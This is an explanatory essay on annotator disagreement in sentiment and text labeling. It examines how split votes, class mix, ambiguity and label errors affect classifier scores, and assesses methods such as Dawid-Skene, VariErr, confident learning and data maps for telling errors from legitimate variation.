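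Kenyon-Dean and colleagues also objected to the common practice of discarding disputed tweets. An earlier dataset, STS-Gold, left out 794 of 3,000 tweets because the votes were not unanimous. In real use, nobody knows in advance which tweets are disputed, so a classifier has to handle them all, and a score on the unanimous tweets alone overstates how well it will do. On Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' own data, a developer who kept only unanimous tweets would report a score of 0.80 instead of 0.67. They recommended publishing every vote and reporting scores for each level of agreement. This advice holds whatever causes the lower scores on disputed tweets.

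### How much of the fall comes from the votes

Part of the fall is mechanical, because a closely divided vote often produces the wrong majority label. Suppose that 60 percent of readers would call a review positive and 40 percent negative. The chance that at least three of five annotators choose negative is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

A perfect model, one that always gives the label most readers would choose, would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of such reviews. The error rate is higher among reviews with a 3-2 vote. If p is the share of readers who prefer the popular label and q the share who prefer the other, five votes split 3-2 for the popular label with probability 10p³q² and 3-2 for the other with probability 10p²q³. So the less popular label wins a fraction q of 3-2 votes, which is 40 percent here.

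This undermines the argument that human error would leave the scores equal. If every tweet were clear and each worker mislabeled one in five at random, a fifth of the 3-2 majority labels would be wrong, and the classifier would lose points on them.

The table uses the earlier invented set of 1,000 reviews, of which 800 are clear and 200 divide readers 70 to 30. The last column is for a model that gives the popular label 80 percent of the time on every review, clear or divided.

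| Vote | Score of a perfect model | Score of an 80% model |
|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 100% | 80% |
| 4-1 | 98% | 79% |
| 3-2 | 74% | 65% |

The 80 percent model is equally good at every review but scores 15 points lower on the 3-2 group. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues' classifier scored 27 points lower, so wrong majority labels could explain roughly half of its drop. They explain almost none of the 12-point drop between unanimous and 4-1 tweets. The comparison is loose because their scores are macro-F1 on three classes and ours are accuracy on two, but it suggests that split tweets really were harder for the classifier.

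Incorrect majority labels can also change which of two classifiers looks better. *STABLEVAL* (2026) points out that removing one annotator can flip any label decided by a single vote, and that a few flips are enough to reorder systems with similar scores.

The mix of classes also differs between the groups. Macro-F1 depends on how common each class is, as both *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explain. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues chose it because they believed otherwise. F1 includes precision, which falls for a rare class when the classifier mistakes many items from a common class for the rare one.

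We can estimate this effect with a hypothetical classifier that recognizes 80 percent of each class and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two. Its macro-F1 is 0.70 on a group that is 78 percent objective, with the rest split evenly between positive and negative, and 0.79 on a group that is 50 percent objective. The class mix would tend to raise the score on the three-vote tweets, so the true fall may be larger than the reported one. Plain accuracy could mislead in the opposite direction, because objective was the actual classifier's easiest class and a group with more objective tweets would get a higher accuracy.

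A better design addresses both problems. To avoid faulty majorities, a developer can sort the reviews by one set of votes and take the gold labels from a new, larger set. If readers divide 70 to 30, the majority of five votes is the less popular label 16 percent of the time, but the majority of 21 votes only about 3 percent. A developer who can't collect that many votes can calculate what a perfect model would score, as above, and compare the classifier with that figure. To control for the class mix, the developer can draw the same number of reviews from each class at each level of agreement, or report recall for each class, which doesn't depend on how common the class is.

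### Tests with more votes and stronger models

Nie and colleagues collected 100 votes per item for textual inference, which makes faulty majorities much rarer. Their models' accuracy still fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least, where some models did no better than chance. Faulty majorities therefore cannot explain most of that fall. Nie and colleagues caution that when people are almost evenly divided, a model can only guess which side is slightly larger.

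The pattern also holds for larger models. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters, was tested on three textual inference benchmarks. Its accuracy was close to perfect on items where people agreed and fell steadily as disagreement increased. The trend was weaker for the smallest version, which has 8 billion parameters.

For sentiment, the best recent evidence comes from Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with financial knowledge labeled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. *FinSentLLM* (2025) describes a system combining several language models that reached 98.5 percent accuracy on the unanimously labeled sentences and 91.0 percent on the whole set. The subsets are nested, so we can work out the accuracy at each level of agreement using the counts in *Reasoning or Overthinking*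 (2025).

| Annotators who chose the majority label | Sentences | Neutral share | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,262 | 61% | 98.5% |
| 75–99% | 1,191 | 64% | 92% |
| 66–74% | 765 | 51% | 82% |
| 50–65% | 627 | 55% | 73% |

These figures are estimates, because the system may have performed differently when trained and tested on each subset. By these estimates, the 29 percent of sentences with less than 75 percent agreement account for about 70 percent of the errors. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where the errors are, although some of them are probably cases where the majority label is wrong.

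### Thirteen models and three coders on the same texts

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked whether language models have trouble with the same texts as people. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes, and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models answered, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers also labeled every text, using the same codebooks and without discussing them.

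Most of these 14 tasks have little to do with sentiment. The two closest to it had the highest and lowest human agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02 (chance level) for emotive rhetoric in parliamentary speeches. One difficulty with the speeches was deciding whether routine thanks and praise count as emotion.

Nakamura and colleagues divided the tasks into seven with alpha above 0.4 and seven below. For each text, they held out one coder and called the text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then compared each model's label with the held-out coder's, and repeated this with each coder held out. In the higher-alpha tasks, average agreement between the models and the held-out coder was 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the lower-alpha tasks, it was 0.81 on clear texts and 0.65 on ambiguous ones.

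This design keeps the coder who supplies the gold label out of the pair that sorts the text, but with only three coders and two labels the separation is incomplete. If the other two disagree, the held-out coder must agree with one of them, so the held-out label is always the majority label. The 0.66 is therefore the rate at which models matched a 2-1 majority. When the held-out coder is the lone dissenter, the other two agree and the text counts as clear, which lowers the score for clear texts. The more reliable tasks had 565 unanimous texts and 135 split ones. Excluding the dissenters' labels gives a match rate of about 93 percent on the unanimous texts, so the real gap is slightly wider.

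Even a perfect model would be marked wrong on some of the split texts. If readers divide 70 to 30, a 2-1 majority matches the label most readers would choose only 70 percent of the time, so the models' 66 percent may be close to the best possible score. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between a model and one human label should not automatically count as the model's error. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the text or codebook. The results so far would also be consistent with the texts being difficult rather than ambiguous, since people and models can miss the same irony.

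### Rewriting one codebook

To test their explanation, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a task about political content in documents on international crises. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models also agreed with the coders much more often, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because they had trouble with the longer rules.

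The coders' improvement may not be due to the new rules alone, because they wrote the rules themselves and had already seen the texts. A test with crowdworkers avoids this problem. Nakamura and colleagues randomly gave 10 workers the old codebook and 12 others the new one, and had them label the same 20 texts. The chance that two workers gave different labels was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. The workers' agreement with the three coders was 60 percent with the old codebook and 66 percent with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

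The better rules therefore removed some of the disagreement, as expected if the old codebook was ambiguous. But this result comes from one task and 20 texts, and Äyräväinen and colleagues found that longer instructions lowered agreement on sentiment.

### Disagreement between models as a signal

Labeling texts with several models costs much less than hiring several annotators, so it would help if models disagreed about the same texts as people do. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement between their 13 models by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, differ. It ranges from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. A split of 11 to 2 gives 2 × (11/13) × (2/13) ≈ 0.26.

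The models disagreed more on texts that divided the human coders. In the more reliable tasks, the average Gini impurity of the models' labels was 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. An impurity of 0.25 corresponds to a split of about 11 to 2 among the models.

Nakamura and colleagues recruited five political scientists to label 20 texts from the study closest to their own field. Ten were the texts on which the models agreed most, and ten were those on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the first group and 60 percent on the second, which makes it less likely that the original coders disagreed only because they lacked expertise.

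Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compared the majority label of three language models with that of three human annotators on the emotions in text passages. The two labels matched on 58.1 percent of all passages, and on 65.8 percent of those where all three models agreed. The models were unanimous on 85 percent of passages, so they often agreed on an answer that most annotators did not choose. The twelve models that Roumeliotis and colleagues tested on star ratings also tended to get the same reviews wrong. A developer can use disagreement between models to choose reviews for extra human votes, but should still sample reviews on which the models agree.

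### Whether one model's uncertainty can replace human votes

A single model can also show uncertainty, by stating a probability or by changing its answer when asked again. But a model's confidence that it has the majority label is different from its estimate of how people would vote. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that divides annotators 60 to 40. A model that picks the majority label with 100 percent confidence is right, and its confidence is justified, but its output doesn't show that four in ten people disagree.

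Ni and colleagues prompted models of five sizes to predict the vote shares on hate speech, chatbot answers and emotions in Reddit comments. Asking a model what share of annotators would say yes worked better than asking for a label ten times and counting the answers. The prompted models still often did worse than small language models that they had trained on thousands of human vote shares. For positive emotion, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.34 for the best trained model and 0.27 for the best prompted one. For negative emotion, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.44.

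Reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models on strongly divided texts. In 85 percent of the cases that Ni and colleagues read, the model's reasoning relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way.

Neither type did well on these texts. Ni and colleagues chose texts on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a program that always answered "50 percent" would be off by at most 17 points. Averaged over model sizes, the prompted models were off by at least 19 points in every setup.

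Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, got similar results with newer models. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models to label 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times each, choosing from 28 labels. The entropy (spread) of the models' answers had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24 with that of the annotators' votes, compared with 0.47 for a version of RoBERTa trained on the same collection.

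Each comment has only three to five annotators, so the human entropies are rough estimates, and even a perfect predictor would correlate only modestly with them. This affects every model equally, so it can't explain RoBERTa's lead. However, RoBERTa would have an unfair advantage if any of the 2,000 comments were in its training data.

The models matched the annotators best on emotions that people name outright, such as gratitude and love, and worst on emotions that readers have to infer, such as approval. GPT-5.4-mini chose neutral 12 percentage points less often than the annotators did, while Qwen3-8B chose it 16 points more often. Adjusting the models' answers to fit human votes on other comments narrowed the gap between the models' and annotators' distributions by up to 14 percent, but RoBERTa remained much closer to the annotators.

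A model's stated confidence can still help to rank items. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models scored educational assessments and stated how confident they were. All three were less confident when human raters had split:

| Model | Average confidence, unanimous raters | Average confidence, split raters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |
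| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |

No single confidence cut-off would work for all the models, because GPT Nano was less confident on items with unanimous raters than Claude Haiku was on items where raters disagreed.

The signal also varies with the task. On one dataset in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), human agreement rose with the model's certainty for two of three models, but less consistently for the third, Qwen3-32B. On another dataset, agreement was highest where each model was most certain, but followed no steady pattern at lower certainty. Label changes across repeated runs are a similarly inconsistent signal. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41 percent of the texts the coders disagreed on and 11 percent of the others, but four of the seven models showed no significant difference.

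Before relying on a model's uncertainty, a developer should therefore check it against a few hundred reviews that each have several human votes. If uncertainty is higher for reviews with split votes, it can help the developer choose which reviews should get more votes, but it can't replace the vote shares.

### Predicting disagreement before anyone votes

A cheaper approach would be to predict disagreement from the text alone and send the texts likely to be disputed to experts. Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues tried this in *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* (2018), using tweets about the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016. They counted a tweet as disputed if no label got more than half the votes, and trained a program on 500 tweets to recognize disputed ones from features such as word choice, punctuation and signs of sarcasm.

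They measured how well the program predicted disagreement by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random disputed tweet above a random undisputed one. It scored 0.55, where random guessing would score 0.5. They then used it to sort new tweets into groups with low, medium and high expected disagreement, and paid workers to label 1,000 from each. Workers disagreed on around 30 percent of the tweets in all three groups, so the sorting had not worked. Retraining on all 3,500 tweets raised the average AUC to 0.61, but individual runs ranged from 0.53 to 0.70.

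Newer work has had somewhat more success, at least on offensive and toxic language. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, report a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement, but their models often underestimated disagreement on texts where annotators held opposing views.

General features of a text are poor predictors of whether people will disagree about it. Nakamura and colleagues tested six, including rare words, negation, hedging and spelling errors. Only length was clearly linked to disagreement among the human coders, who disagreed more often on longer texts. They suggest that disagreement depends on how a passage relates to the rules of the task. For example, "Thank you for your hard work" is easy to read, but coders need a rule for whether it counts as emotive rhetoric.

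## Telling label errors, difficult reviews and ambiguous reviews apart

Developers can use votes and model scores to find disputed reviews, but not to determine why they are disputed. That requires asking the annotators to look at the reviews again. Researchers expect different things from this second look because they disagree about what a label is.

### Three views of a split vote

The oldest view is that every item has one true label, which annotators report with some error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) applies this view to patient records, where several doctors may write down different answers from the same patient. Its method estimates how often each doctor errs even when nobody knows the true answers. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates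 from that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

The probability that a given label is the true one is proportional to how common that label is, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did if it were true. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case with three annotators and two categories. They number the categories, but the arithmetic is the same for sentiment:

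| | If the review is negative | If the review is positive |
|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that annotator A votes negative | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that annotator B votes negative | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that annotator C votes positive | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the review is positive is 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 89 percent, even though two of the three annotators voted negative. It is this high because positive reviews are common and annotators A and B often label them negative.

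Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to word meanings, with up to 25 crowdworkers labeling each sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of the words, yet the method identified the right meaning with near certainty in most sentences. This is good evidence that low agreement can come from the annotators rather than the text.

But near-certainty doesn't show that a text has only one defensible label, because the method assumes that it does. Suppose the two labels are equally common, every annotator is right 80 percent of the time, and 20 annotators split 14 to 6. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds for the majority label are 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. The method would give the same odds if the split arose because 30 percent of careful readers read the review the other way.

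Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject the assumption that every example has one correct interpretation. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expresses between two terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. People disagreed about a sentence reporting that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat the disease, but the sentence doesn't say so. Aroyo and Welty conclude that disagreement measures how clearly a sentence expresses a relation. But the DDT sentence could also be a difficult one, with a single right answer that some readers miss.

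Aroyo and Welty also argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to label a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the capital as placing her in the capital. Similarly, a rule to always label implied thanks as positive would make the vote on the chilli chicken review unanimous without making the diner's feelings any clearer.

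If a worker keeps disagreeing with the crowd and agrees with hardly anyone, they count that worker's labels as low quality rather than treating the disagreement as informative. They leave the least clear sentences out of this calculation so that workers aren't penalized for being assigned them.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between labels, because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve variation for its own sake, because it reflects the range of human values. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

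None of these arguments shows whether a particular dissenting label is legitimate. Plank calls distinguishing errors from variation an open challenge. People who hold the mixed view, that a dataset contains both, have done the most to build a test to tell them apart.

The views predict different results when annotators recheck their labels. If a split review has one true label, the annotators who got it wrong should withdraw their votes once they notice what they missed. If the review is ambiguous, people on both sides should keep their labels and find the other side's reasons sensible. On the mixed view, annotators will withdraw some votes, but some reviews will still have two labels.

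### A second look with written reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested this on textual inference. They drew 500 items from ChaosNLI, all of which had divided their original annotators, and used this procedure:

1. Four annotators label every item separately. They may choose more than one label, and they write a one-sentence reason for each.
2. At least a month later, the same four people receive all the labels and reasons for each item, including their own, without names.
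3. They decide whether each reason makes sense for its label.
4. A label counts as an error on an item if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

In one example, the context says that a newspaper's price for preprints (inserted advertising) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered neutral because the context gives no upper limit, and all four annotators later accepted both of their explanations. One annotator chose contradiction because the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but rejected this explanation in the second round. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, although two of the other annotators accepted the explanation.

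| | Before the second look | After annotators rejected their own reasons | Keeping only reasons that most of the other annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators withdrew 11 percent of their labels. When each label is counted once per item, 129 of 878, or 15 percent, were errors. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, since annotators rejected many labels but many items still had more than one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 items were "self-identified as errors". This figure probably counts items on which at least one annotator rejected a reason of their own. It can't be the number of items with an error under their definition, because only 129 labels were errors.

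These figures don't measure how common errors are in ordinary data, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only disputed items. They may also overstate ambiguity, because a person can agree that the reason for a label makes sense while still thinking that another label fits better.

Annotators withdrew only 6 percent of their neutral labels, compared with 16 percent of their entailment labels and 18 percent of their contradiction labels. Their colleagues rejected another 92 neutral labels that the original annotators stood by. In textual inference, as in sentiment, an annotator who is unsure can easily defend a neutral label.

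The procedure doesn't separate label errors from difficult texts, because annotators see everyone's reasons at the same time as their own. One person may withdraw a label because they made a careless mistake, and another because a colleague's reason pointed out irony that they had missed. The first is a label error and the second a difficult text, but the procedure counts both as errors. A developer can separate them by asking annotators for a fresh label before showing them the other reasons.

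Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the labels and 15 on the second round, so the 500 items took roughly 164 hours, or 20 minutes per item. Because the procedure takes this long, it makes sense to use it only for disputed reviews and those that a detector flags.

### Splitting disagreement into its sources

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues used the same data to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes. They borrow an idea from survey research, where an answer is a true value plus several kinds of error:

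Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here Y_ijt is the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from reviews |
|---|---|---|
| μ_j | The item's true label | |
| β_j | Difficulty that affects everyone | Irony that most readers miss |
| ρ_i | A lasting tendency of the annotator | Someone who takes polite wording for praise |
| σ_ijt | A momentary slip | A tired annotator who clicks the wrong button |

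Labels such as "positive" are not numbers, so Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a tendency to answer correctly and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. To allow for more than one truth, they replace the shared μ_j with a separate value for each annotator:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, is the annotator's own settled reading of the item. The true label for the chilli chicken review therefore differs between an annotator who always counts a reviewer's implied thanks as praise and one who never does. Momentary slips are still errors, because they depart from the annotator's own reading.

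The model can help separate an annotator's personal reading of a review from a careless mistake. But its term β_j represents both difficulty and ambiguity, so it can't separate a difficult review with one right answer from an ambiguous review with two.

#### The variance test

To find out whether a task has one shared truth or several, Chew and colleagues look at who accepted whose labels in the second round. They model the chance that judge k accepts the label that annotator i gave to item j:

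logit P(accept) = α + u_i + u_k + u_j + u_ik

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and α is the average. The other terms measure how much acceptance varies with the labeler (u_i), the judge (u_k), the item (u_j) and the labeler-judge pair (u_ik). If there is one truth and some items are harder than others, most of the variation should come from the items. If people hold different truths, more should come from the labelers and the pairs, because people who read texts alike will keep accepting each other's labels.

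| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pair of annotator and judge | 0.23 |
| Person who gave the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit several individual truths better than one shared truth, but their own test doesn't clearly support this. They say individual truths should make the variance for annotators and pairs much larger than the variance for items. Here, the item variance is four times the pair variance and almost fifty times the annotator variance.

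The largest figure is for variation between judges, and it may have little to do with how they read the texts. A typical judge accepted about 90 percent of labels. A judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76 percent, and one a standard deviation more lenient about 97 percent. The variation could reflect how readily people say that a reason "makes sense". With only four annotators, one strict person could produce most of it.

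Their other results have similar problems. The odds of an error, judged against a consensus label, were nine times as high on ambiguous items. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, and where annotators gave two labels, at least one must differ from the consensus. When they counted only labels that annotators themselves withdrew, errors depended very little on the item and a great deal on the annotator (a variance of 1.41). Some people are much readier than others to admit a mistake, so a developer should not assume a label is correct because the annotator stood by it.

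They also report variation between occasions, which the equation for slips requires, but nobody labeled the items twice. Their two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same answer, so the data can't show how many mistakes were momentary.

#### What carries over to sentiment

The variances themselves do not apply to reviews, because they come from four people, three of them students of computational linguistics, judging inference items that earlier annotators had disputed. Chew and colleagues name sentiment as a task where the true label may differ between annotators, but they have no sentiment data. Reviews also differ from inference items because a review's author has a real opinion, sometimes recorded in a star rating.

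A developer can reuse the design by having several people label the same reviews, give reasons, judge one another's reasons and repeat some of the work later. The developer can then run the variance test on the project's own data, but would need many more than four annotators for a trustworthy result.

### What automatic detectors flag

Sending every review through a second look would cost too much, so developers use software to pick out suspicious labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning on ten well-known datasets, two of them collections of reviews. It works as follows:

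1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the rest, rotating the parts so that no text is predicted by a version trained on it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives that label on texts that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Count a text as probably mislabeled if the classifier's probability for a different label reaches that label's threshold.
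4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels in the whole set are wrong.
5. Flag that many texts, starting with those where the classifier most strongly prefers another label to the given one.

If reviews labeled positive get an average probability of 0.85 for positive, a review labeled negative counts as suspicious when its probability for positive is at least 0.85. Using a separate threshold for each label keeps the method from flagging a label just because the classifier is generally less sure of it, which matters for neutral reviews.

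Northcutt and colleagues then showed each flagged text to five crowdworkers, who could choose the given label, the classifier's label, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, the researchers counted that label as an error.

| | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25,000 | 9,996,437 |
| Flagged | 1,310 | 533,249 |
| Checked by workers | 1,310 | 1,000 |
| Most workers kept the given label | 585 | 268 |
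| No answer got a majority | 552 | 430 |
| Most workers chose the classifier's label | 173 | 302 |
| Reported error rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The reported error rates include reviews on which the workers reached no majority. These make up 76 percent of the "errors" on IMDB and 59 percent on Amazon. Five votes between two labels always produce a majority, so some workers must have chosen "both" or "neither" for these reviews, which look more like mixed or neutral reviews than mislabeled ones. If we count only the reviews on which most workers preferred the other label, the error rate falls to about 0.7 percent on IMDB and 1.6 percent on Amazon.

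Even those may not be errors. Both sets have rating-derived labels, so these reviews may simply be discrepant.

The method also misses errors. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, experts found a problem with 16 percent of the labels that the method had not flagged, compared with 41 percent of those it had flagged. Nobody did this check on the reviews, so the number of doubtful labels among them is unknown.

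Correcting label errors can change which model scores best. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet photographs whose labels workers had corrected. The model that scored best against the original labels fell to 29th against the corrected ones, and the worst rose to first. Part of this change may be an artifact. A correction counted only if workers agreed with the label proposed by the model that flagged the error, and models from that model's family took the top two places. On the full test set, the corrections left the rankings largely unchanged.

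#### The blind spot

A flag means only that the classifier gives a high probability to a different label. Suppose a review's gold label is neutral and the classifier gives positive a probability of 0.95. The annotator may have clicked the wrong button. The review may be ironic and the classifier may have missed the irony, in which case the label is correct and the review is difficult. Or the gold label may reflect a reading that a minority of careful people share. The probability alone can't distinguish these cases, so a developer who automatically replaces flagged labels will fix some mistakes but will also overwrite minority readings and the correct labels of difficult reviews, from which the classifier could learn most.

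Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and Dawid and Skene make the same assumption for each annotator. This assumption is doubtful for sentiment, where wrong labels are more common on some texts, such as sarcastic ones.

#### Watching a model as it trains

Another kind of detector uses the training process. A developer trains a classifier in several passes over the data and, after each pass, records the probability the classifier gives to each text's assigned label. A chart called a data map plots each text by the mean and standard deviation of its probabilities.

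| Review | Probability of its label after passes 1–4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The classifier learned A's label at once, kept changing its prediction for B and never predicted C's label. A text like C is probably mislabeled, though C may instead be a review whose irony the classifier never learned to recognize. Researchers call texts like B "ambiguous", but the word describes the classifier's behavior, and readers may all agree about B. Plank reports that training on texts like B has helped models handle unfamiliar data, which is a good reason not to delete them as noise.

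#### Estimating difficulty from the votes

Item response theory, which test designers use to grade exam questions, works from the votes alone. In its simplest form, the chance that a person answers correctly depends on the gap between their ability a and the question's difficulty d:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If d is 2, a person with an ability of 3 has a 73 percent chance of being right, and a person with an ability of 1 has a 27 percent chance. The formula requires a known correct answer to every question, but later versions estimate the answers along with the abilities.

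An ambiguous review can look the same as a very difficult one because both divide the votes. But the annotators who do best on other reviews should mostly take the same side on a difficult review, while ability shouldn't predict which side a person takes on an ambiguous one. Using this difference to tell them apart takes more than five votes per review, from annotators who have labeled enough other reviews to show how accurate they are.

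#### Testing detectors on known errors

VariErr contains both label errors and legitimate variation, so we can use it to test how well detectors separate the two. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had each detector rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious, then scored the ranking by average precision, which is higher when the 129 errors are closer to the top. A random order scores 14.7 and a perfect one 100.

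| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Data map, mean probability | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4, reading the written reasons | 31.3 | 46 |
| How few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5 | 35 |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| How few colleagues accepted the reasons | 46.5 | 47 |

The data map was little better than chance. Between 18 and 30 of the top 100 labels from each training-based method were the only valid label for their item, compared with at most 11 for GPT-4 and each of the human methods.

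GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the annotators' colleagues did. It had an advantage over the data map because it could read the written reasons, so a developer who collects only labels can't expect the same result. Much stronger models have come out since this test in 2024, so its scores underestimate what language models can do now. A developer can still use them the same way, by collecting a reason with each label, asking the model how well the reason supports the label, and having people review the labels with the weakest support.

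Weber-Genzel and colleagues got the best result when they ranked labels by how few of the four annotators chose them and used the data map to break ties. This method scored 50.4, higher than fellow annotators' judgments, and needs no second round of annotation. A developer can therefore start with labels that only one annotator chose and that the classifier also gives a low probability.

### Disagreement that builds up during a project

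Some label errors come from how annotators work, and a developer may be able to spot them in the labeling records before rereading any text. After a short training round, three students labeled Setswana tweets for Abdulmumin and colleagues in seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, as measured by a version of kappa that ignores how common each label is.

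About 70 percent of the disagreements were between negative and neutral. Pairs of annotators split this way 1,448 times, compared with 420 times between positive and neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event is neutral and openly critical wording is negative. Abdulmumin and colleagues think the boundary stayed unclear because political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic, so they treat this part of the disagreement as real ambiguity.

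They blame the decline in agreement on the way the annotators worked. Their discussion section says that confusion between negative and neutral was stable, while confusion between all pairs of labels spread in the last three batches. But their results section says that annotators disagreed more often between negative and neutral in the later batches, and that confusion involving the rarer labels stayed negligible. Either way, the ambiguity of the tweets can't fully explain the decline unless the later tweets were harder. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly it was in Setswana.

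Haste doesn't explain it either. The annotators did speed up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that happened between the first two batches, when agreement was still high. Tweets on which they disagreed had taken no less time than the others. Two other signs fit better. Two of the annotators gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were no longer judging each tweet separately. The annotators also drifted apart in time:

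| Time between the first and last vote on a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a frame of mind, and they recommend having everyone finish each batch within a fixed period. But the 0.98 agreement is suspiciously high, since individual annotators in other sentiment projects don't agree with themselves that well. Three people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together and talking. If so, the early agreement was too high, and following the advice would improve the score without improving the labels. Rechecking some early and late tweets would settle this, but nobody did.

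### Preference data as a warning about "error" rates

Some of the strongest claims for legitimate variation come from the data that companies use to train AI assistants, in which people compare two answers to the same request. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets with several votes per pair. Annotators preferred different answers in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2, and more than 30 percent overall. These figures exclude pairs for which every annotator had only a slight preference.

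Three of the researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The most common cause was length, since some people wanted a fuller answer and others a shorter one. Length contributed to 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Vague requests contributed to about a fifth in each dataset.

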